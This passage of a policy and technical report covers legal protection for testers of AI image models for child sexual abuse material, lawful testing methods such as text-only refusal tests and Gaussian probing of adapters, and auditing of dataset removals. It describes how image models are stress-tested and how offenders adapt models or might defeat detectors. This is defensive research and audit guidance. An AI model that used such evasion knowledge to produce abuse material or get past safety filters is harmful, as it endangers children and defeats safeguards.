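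The section does not protect anyone by itself. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* describes how the defence was designed to work when the government proposed it:

1. The Secretary of State drafts regulations that create the defence, and Parliament must approve them.
2. The Secretary of State authorises particular people or organisations to test. Parliament does not vote on each one.
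3. An authorised tester who follows the rules has a defence if the work would otherwise amount to one of the listed offences.

The memorandum does not limit authorisation to one kind of organisation, and mentions people in government departments and organisations with a "legitimate need" to test. MLex's *AI developers to face new UK testing rules* (2025) gives the Internet Watch Foundation as an example of an approved tester. The wording could also cover an AI company or a university if the minister chose to authorise one.

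The defence covers testers who investigate whether someone made or adapted a tool to create illegal material, or whether an ordinary tool could be used to create it. The second kind of investigation matters more to most developers because their models have lawful purposes.

An earlier version of the bill covered only abuse-image generators. The defence described in Hanson's letter also covers testing whether a model gives advice on grooming children, or produces extreme pornography or intimate images made without consent. The defence applies throughout the UK, and ministers can update the list of offences with Parliament's approval.

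The UK Government proposed these safeguards:

- Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, and change, suspend or withdraw it.
- Regulations can make it a crime to break a condition, with a fine as the maximum penalty.
- Testers can be charged fees to cover the cost of authorising and monitoring them.

The regulations and conditions will have to settle most practical questions, such as how long a tester may keep an image and who may see it. They should also address tests that use a real person's likeness. Mai and colleagues point out that generating a new image can itself victimise someone again, and a licence to test does not prevent that harm.

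Nobody can use the defence yet. In November 2026 Mai and colleagues wrote that it "has yet to be implemented" and that work to put it into operation was under way. Until the government makes regulations and authorises testers, section 111 does not protect a UK developer that tries to generate an abuse image. The Act has a separate defence for people who possess an illegal image generator to prevent or investigate crime, but it does not cover the images that a test produces.

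### Arkansas and the proposed federal safe harbours

Arkansas's law on possessing CSAM makes an exception for adversarial testing. Mithani notes that such state exceptions give no protection from stricter federal laws. A company in Arkansas could therefore face federal charges for possessing an image that state law allows. This risk would remain even if every other state adopted the same exception.

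Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, wants Congress to create a narrow safe harbour that would let technology companies red team their models without fear of prosecution. She recommends a short bill like the REPORT Act, which passed the Senate unanimously. The PROACTIV bill would not provide this protection, because its immunity covers finding and removing abuse images in datasets but not generating new ones.

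The Justice Department could act sooner by publishing a policy against charging good-faith testers. It did something similar in 2022 for security researchers, who had feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for finding and reporting software flaws. But a later administration could withdraw such a policy, and it would not bind state prosecutors. An executive order could be revoked just as easily. The department could also make private agreements with individual companies, but Pfefferkorn argues that this would not work for the whole industry.

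OpenAI has asked for a safe harbour for good-faith testing, but Kale and colleagues would limit testing to vetted institutions. The proposals differ mainly in who decides that a tester is trustworthy. A prosecutor or court would decide after the test under a good-faith rule, while an official decides beforehand under a vetting scheme like the UK's.

### Objections to protecting testers

Limiting the protection to a company's employees and contractors, as Pfefferkorn suggests, would make it harder for offenders to pose as safety workers. But it could exclude independent researchers and still cover an offender who sets up a company. Vetting each organisation in advance deals with both problems, but it is slower, and a government could refuse to authorise its critics.

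The objection that a safe harbour would help large technology companies is a good reason to limit the protection, but not to refuse it. Congress could protect testing without protecting a company that finds a serious flaw and releases the model anyway. It could also require companies that test to record each failure and their response to it, which would make a careless release easier to prove.

The NSPCC, a British children's charity, has the opposite concern. It thinks the UK defence requires too little of developers, and it wants testing to be compulsory. If testing is optional, a developer can avoid both the cost of testing and the embarrassment of learning that its model is unsafe. The developers whose models most need testing are probably the most likely to skip it.

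The NSPCC is right that companies offering image generators to the public should have a duty to test them, but the legal protection for testing has to come first. Otherwise the law would require companies to run tests that could send their staff to prison. Not every company would need to generate abuse images itself. A small developer could submit its model to an authorised tester or use tests that create nothing illegal. If the model is open-weight, the developer should do one of these before release.

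### Tests that create nothing illegal

A tester can replace the illegal subject with a harmless one, as in the experiments that used children wearing glasses. Kale and colleagues ran a similar test with adults. They trained image models on pictures of blonde people and pictures of people wearing glasses, but no picture showed both. The models could still generate images of blonde people in glasses when the training data included enough examples of each.

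This kind of test measures whether a model can combine two subjects. Mai and colleagues say the result may not carry over to abuse images because the model may represent the real material differently from the stand-in, and because offenders may modify models in ways the experiment does not imitate. Once section 111 is in operation, an authorised organisation could repeat the test on the real material.

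A tester can also check separately whether a model can draw children and whether it can draw nude adults. Both checks can be lawful. Mithani reports Thorn's view that a model with both abilities is capable of generating sexual images of children. Having both is a sensible warning sign for an open-weight model, because users can remove any safeguards around it. The checks are less useful for a company's private service, because they do not measure whether the service would block the combination.

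The developer of a private service can test refusals using only text. In many chatbots, a language model reads the request and decides whether to pass it to a separate image generator. The tester disconnects the generator so that no image can be produced, sends prohibited requests, and records whether the language model refuses or tries to pass them on. The same setup can test a filter that screens requests before they reach the generator.

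The number of requests determines how much a perfect score means. If a system refuses all n requests in a random sample, the highest failure rate still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n for large n

A model that refuses all 1,000 test requests could still have a true failure rate of about 0.3%. If users made a million similar requests, as many as 3,000 could get through. The real number could be higher, because offenders look for weaknesses rather than sending random requests.

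Text-only testing can carry legal risk too, as the UK suggests by covering grooming advice in its legal defence for testing. These tests also don't examine the image generator itself. If a prohibited request passes the filter, the tester knows that a safeguard failed but not what the generator would have produced.

Letting the generator start, measuring its internal activity and stopping it before the picture is finished may not avoid legal risk. A prosecutor could argue that the prohibited request was already an attempt, or that the unfinished output is CSAM, because US Justice Department guidance counts data that someone can convert into such an image as CSAM. Stopping the request before it reaches the generator avoids this risk.

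### Inspecting an adapter without making an image

Researchers at MIT, Boston University and Thorn have developed a way to test adapters without using a prompt. Adapters are small files that change what an existing image model produces. Offenders use them to specialise a model in abuse images and can easily exchange them. Hosting platforms cannot safely check a suspicious adapter by generating pictures with it.

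Suriyakumar and colleagues call their method Gaussian probing. The tester adds the adapter to its base model, feeds in random noise and records the model's internal activity without turning the result into a picture. The tester repeats this with more noise and averages the recordings:

Φ = (1/m) × (H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₘ)

Here m is the number of noise samples, and each H is a list of numbers summarising the activity for one sample. Their average, Φ, works as a signature of how the adapter changes the model. A classifier learns to distinguish the signatures of harmless, adult and CSAM-specialised adapters.

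The researchers compared about 1,000 harmless and adult adapters from the sharing platform Civitai with 126 adapters specialised for CSAM. Authorised organisations kept the illegal adapters, and the researchers never possessed them. The classifier caught all 126. The fourth column uses the formula for a perfect score to show how many the classifier might miss in a larger sample.

| Base model | CSAM adapters tested | Missed | Miss rate that the result cannot rule out | Harmless adapters wrongly flagged |
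|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 0 | 15% | Under 1% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 0 | 8% | Under 1% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 0 | 4% | 4.21% |

The method also flagged roughly 2% to 4% of the adult adapters as CSAM. Some of these flags may be correct, since people could have trained those adapters partly on abuse images. The researchers used only four noise samples per adapter for FLUX.1-dev, compared with 512 for the other models, because of computing and security constraints. The smaller sample may have contributed to FLUX.1-dev's higher rate of false alarms.

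Suriyakumar and colleagues do not claim that the method would be nearly perfect in use, and false alarms would be a problem for a large platform. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 adapters in a month, of which 100 are specialised for CSAM and the rest are harmless. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the method would flag all 100 and another 999 by mistake. At 4.21%, it would flag about 4,200 by mistake. Staff could not check the flagged adapters by generating images, so they would have to rely on other evidence, such as the adapter's description and the uploader's history, or refer the cases to the police. A platform could reasonably delay publishing a flagged adapter, but should not treat the flag as proof of a crime.

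The researchers also checked whether the classifier was relying on superficial differences in how people had trained the adapters. They changed adult and harmless adapters to remove one such difference without changing how the adapters behaved. Gaussian probing worked as well as before, while a classifier that read the weights more directly got worse. They tested only one kind of change, and offenders might find others that defeat the method.

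*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) proposes a test that takes less compute because it reads a signature from the adapter's weights without running the model. This would suit a platform with many uploads, and because the test generates no images, it avoids any argument about unfinished ones.

A developer cannot use either test to find out whether a general image model can produce abuse material. Gaussian probing detects an adapter trained directly for that purpose. It was not designed to find a harmful ability that arises when someone combines several harmless adapters, or when a base model combines subjects from lawful pictures. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave testing base models to future research. Before releasing a base model, a developer can test it with stand-ins and check separately for the subjects it might combine, but only an authorised tester could confirm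 how it responds to a request for abuse material.

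## Checking and recording that the removal was done

Auditors, regulators and courts usually have to judge a removal after it has happened, using the dataset, the model and whatever records the developer kept. The records are normally the best evidence. Public documents rarely give enough detail. For example, the EU's training-content summary only has to describe the measures in general terms.

### Records to ask for

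| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A list of every file before and after, with hashes | Which items left the dataset, and when | Whether someone still has the old version |
| The source, date and size of each hash list | That the developer searched for material known by that date | Unlisted material |
| Reports to NCMEC or its equivalent | When the developer knew, and whom it told | Whether it deleted its working copies |
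| Notices to people who downloaded the data | That the developer asked them to delete it | Whether they did |
| A list of models, with the dataset version behind each | Which models learned from the old data | What those models still hold |

LAION's public log for Re-LAION-5B is an example of the second kind of record. For each batch of hashes, LAION gives the date, source, size and number of matches. On 22 February 2024 it compared the dataset with 1.5 million hashes from the IWF and found 11 matches. A month later it used an IWF list of 2.2 million hashes, which covered more categories, and the total rose to 18. An auditor who read only that LAION "used the IWF list" could not tell which search it meant.

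The totals should also add up. LAION says the original dataset had more than 5.85 billion entries, and that it removed 65 million for one new version and 176 million for a stricter one. Even the stricter version should therefore have at least 5.67 billion entries, but LAION puts Re-LAION-5B at 5.53 billion and does not explain the difference of roughly 150 million. The reason may be harmless, such as entries with no stored hash to compare, but an auditor should ask for a written explanation.

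Reports from outsiders are useful because the developer did not write them. The Stanford Internet Observatory sent the image addresses it found to NCMEC and C3P, so both had a record independent of LAION's. Old messages can also show what a curator knew. When a researcher asked about illegal images, a LAION engineer replied that "there's no guarantee all of them are out", according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024).

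A dataset's host can recall copies more easily if it knows who has them. Anyone could download LAION-5B, so LAION had to ask publicly for people to delete their copies. People who want Re-LAION-5B must first state their affiliation, which should make a second recall more effective.

### What a random sample can prove

If a random sample of n items from a dataset contains nothing illegal, the illegal share of the whole dataset could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The same rule applies to a perfect score on a refusal test.

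A sample of 3 million items with no illegal ones puts the share of illegal items in the full dataset below about one in a million. A dataset of 5.85 billion items could still contain up to about 5,850 illegal ones. The original LAION-5B, with its 2,236 suspect links, would have had about a 32% chance of passing this test.

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every illegal item in the sample. If the check catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 11,700. To rule out even one remaining item at the same confidence, the auditor would have to check 95% of the dataset. It makes more sense to scan the whole dataset against hash lists and describe the result as "no listed material found".

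Sampling works much better for limits of several per cent, like those in China's 2024 rules. If reviewers reject 120 of 4,000 random items, the true share of unacceptable content is probably between 2.5% and 3.5%, which is enough to show that it is below 4%.

A sample can also prove that a removal failed, because it only has to contain one confirmed item that should have been removed. Hong and colleagues, for example, found faces that CommonPool's blurring had missed.

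### Searching the whole dataset

An index lets an auditor search a whole text dataset for a particular passage, name or web address. Altemir Marinas and colleagues built one for the Italian, German, Swiss German and French parts of FineWeb-2, about 1.5 terabytes of web text. Like the index of a book, theirs lists each word with the documents and positions where it occurs, so a search does not have to reread the text. Indexing the German part, the largest, took about eight hours.

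The index supports searches for an exact phrase, for words in any order and for misspellings. Most searches took a fraction of a second, but those that allowed for misspellings averaged about 3.5 seconds in German. A search of such an index can find a small cluster of harmful pages that a random sample would probably miss.

The researchers tested the index by searching for random passages from the Swiss German data, and they found 99.5% of the 300-word passages. A search with no results is therefore strong evidence that an exact passage is gone, but a reworded version could remain.

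An auditor still has to read the results. When the team searched a related English dataset for the claim that vaccines cause autism, the top results included pages refuting it, so counting matches would have overstated the amount of misinformation.

Every search method needs testing on cases where the answer is known. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched four public datasets for official texts that had later been corrected or withdrawn. In the first trial on EU laws, the search gave the right answer in only 24 of 30 cases. After Gracia changed the search rule, it was right in all 30 new cases. An auditor can test a hash scan similarly by adding harmless files to a copy of the dataset and their hashes to the list of hashes to search for. If the scan misses those files, a clean result is not evidence that the removal was done.

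An index also holds much of the text it covers, so a developer that deletes a person's CV from the dataset has to delete it from the index too.

### Testing whether a model learned from an item

Membership inference is an attempt to determine from a model's behaviour whether a particular item was in its training data. Models usually predict text they trained on slightly better than similar new text, but it is hard to know how well a model would have predicted the item without training on it. The strongest tests estimate this by training many reference models, some with the item and some without, and checking which group the model being tested resembles.

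Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models with up to about a billion parameters. They scored each membership test by how often it ranked a random training item above a random item from outside the training data, so guessing would score 0.5. When models were trained on each text once, as is common in pretraining, the best score was 0.699, and the score for the largest model was 0.553. In another experiment, training a model twice on half as much text raised the score from 0.620 to 0.744, so repeated items are easier to detect.

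A better test would not solve the problem, according to Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*. To count as proof, a test needs a known and low rate of false accusations, and measuring that rate would mean retraining the suspect model many times without the item. Testers have tried two shortcuts:

- They compare the item with text written after the model's training ended. The test may then detect only that one text is newer.
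- They compare a published book with the author's unpublished drafts. But publication also leads to reviews and quotations, so a model can know something of a book without having trained on the book itself.

Zhang and colleagues accept three other kinds of evidence as sound: long passages that the model reproduces, watermarks that the owner added before publication, and random markers called canaries. For example, a news site could add a random nine-digit number to each article. The tester later ranks all N possible numbers by how well the model predicts them. If the model never saw the real number, the chance that the number ranks among the top k is at most k/N. With a billion possible numbers, the real one would rank in the top 1,000 by luck at most one time in a million. The owner must add the number before anyone collects the article, so this method cannot help with data that has already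 been collected.

In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) tested nine membership inference methods and concluded that they are not sufficient evidence on their own when a developer has a motive to hide what it trained on. They note that the 2025 fair use ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic* relied on documents and the company's admissions, without technical analysis of the model.

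Proving that a model no longer reflects an item is even harder than proving that a developer used it, because a weak test will find no trace of the item whether or not the model still reflects it. *SMI* (2026) calls this "illusory forgetting". *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) finds that no way of verifying unlearning is yet both accurate and broadly applicable. It also notes that the person who asked for the removal rarely sees the training process or the model's internal state.

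Membership inference is particularly unsuitable for abuse images because the tester needs the image itself. An auditor can check more directly whether an image was used by comparing its hash with the list of training files. If the developer says it retrained the model, the auditor also needs the log of the new run to confirm that the run read only the cleaned files and did not start from the old weights.

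### Withdrawn datasets that stay in use

Withdrawing a dataset often does little to stop people from using it. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) studied two datasets of images of people, which their creators withdrew in April 2019 after criticism of how they had collected the data.

| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original still available | Yes, on two sites | Not found |
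| Derived datasets still available with original images | 5 | 2 |
| Repositories still offering models trained on it | 20 | None found |
| Uses found in a 20% sample of papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 |

Scaling up the last row gives estimates of roughly 270 and 365 uses in the year after the withdrawals, mostly through derived datasets. Researchers may not have known they should stop. The MS-Celeb-1M website showed only filler text, and Microsoft told a journalist it had taken the dataset down because "the research challenge is over". *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) cites a study of six prominent withdrawals, three of which came with no stated reason. The paper recommends that repositories keep a page for each withdrawn dataset with a clear warning, a version history and a named contact.

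Withdrawn material still reaches training data. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a collection of scientific papers for training language models, contains about 12,200 papers that journals retracted before December 2022, or about a third of the retracted papers in the search. For 79% of those 12,200, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction. An AI model did most of the checking, so these figures are less certain than those from a human review would be, but the problem is clearly common.

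LAION-5B is also still used as a starting point for new datasets. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026), in *MONET*, built an image dataset partly from its original English-language section. They kept only the entries that also appear in the stricter version of Re-LAION, which removed 1.29 million images. LAION had asked holders of old copies to do this. But they checked only the images from LAION against Re-LAION. If a removed image was also in COYO, another web dataset they used, it could have ended up in the new dataset unless their nudity classifiers caught it.

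### Recording removals without pointing to the material

For retracted papers, Gracia recommends attaching a link to the retraction notice, so that anyone building a dataset can drop or label the paper. But publishing an exact list of removed links to abuse images would be dangerous, because it would help people find any that still work.

LAION avoided this by hiding the illegal links among millions of other removals. Human Rights Watch had also reported 399 links as possibly revealing private information about children. LAION could confirm only some of these reports, but it removed every reported link that matched its dataset and hid these removals in the same way.

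This protection depends on large batches. If a host publishes a new version after each complaint, two versions may differ by a single picture. Removed items can also remain available in older versions. Aubin and colleagues plan to apply takedown requests only to the latest version of MONET and leave older ones online so that others can reproduce their experiments. Since the dataset includes the image files, a removed picture would still be available there. A host should block public access to any version that contains unlawful items and keep only a description of it.

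Because the list is secret, outsiders cannot check LAION's figure of 2,236 links. A developer could give the exact list to a body that may lawfully hold it, such as C3P, and publish only the total and a single hash of the whole file. The hash does not reveal the links, but an auditor with access to the list can recompute it to confirm that nobody has changed the file. The developer should add a long random string to the file before hashing it, so that nobody can test guesses against the hash.

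An independent timestamp can also show that the list existed by a certain date, but not that it is complete. Gracia used the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that is very hard to alter, to date the plans for each search. For three steps, the timestamp came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so it could not prove that the plan came first.

### Testing the model again

If a developer retrains or alters a model after a removal, it should run the same safety tests on the old and new versions. With 1,000 requests per model and refusal rates near 90%, a difference of less than about 2.6 percentage points could be due to chance.

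Deleting known illegal items is unlikely on its own to affect recognition, so if recognition drops sharply, the auditor should ask what else the developer removed or changed.

### Checklist

1. Identify the legal duty and whether it covers the dataset, copies held by others, the model or its output.
2. Compare the file lists from before and after the removal, and account for every difference in the totals.
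3. Record the source, date, size and type of each hash list, and confirm that the scan finds harmless test files.
4. Check that the developer made any required reports on time and isolated the copies it must preserve.
5. Look for the removed items in captions, duplicates, backups, search indexes and older public versions.
6. Confirm that the host told known recipients what to delete, and that its public notice explains the withdrawal without identifying the items.
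7. List every model trained on the old data, including unreleased ones, and state whether the developer deleted, retrained, altered or filtered each one.
8. For a retrained model, check the training log against the cleaned file list. For an altered model, do not accept a failed membership test as proof of removal.
9. Set a date to repeat the scan with newer hash lists.
10. Test the new model's recognition on lawful examples, and ask an authorised holder to test any abuse-image detector on real material.
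11. Test refusal with direct and indirect requests, without generating illegal output, and include requests the model should answer, such as a child asking how to report abuse.
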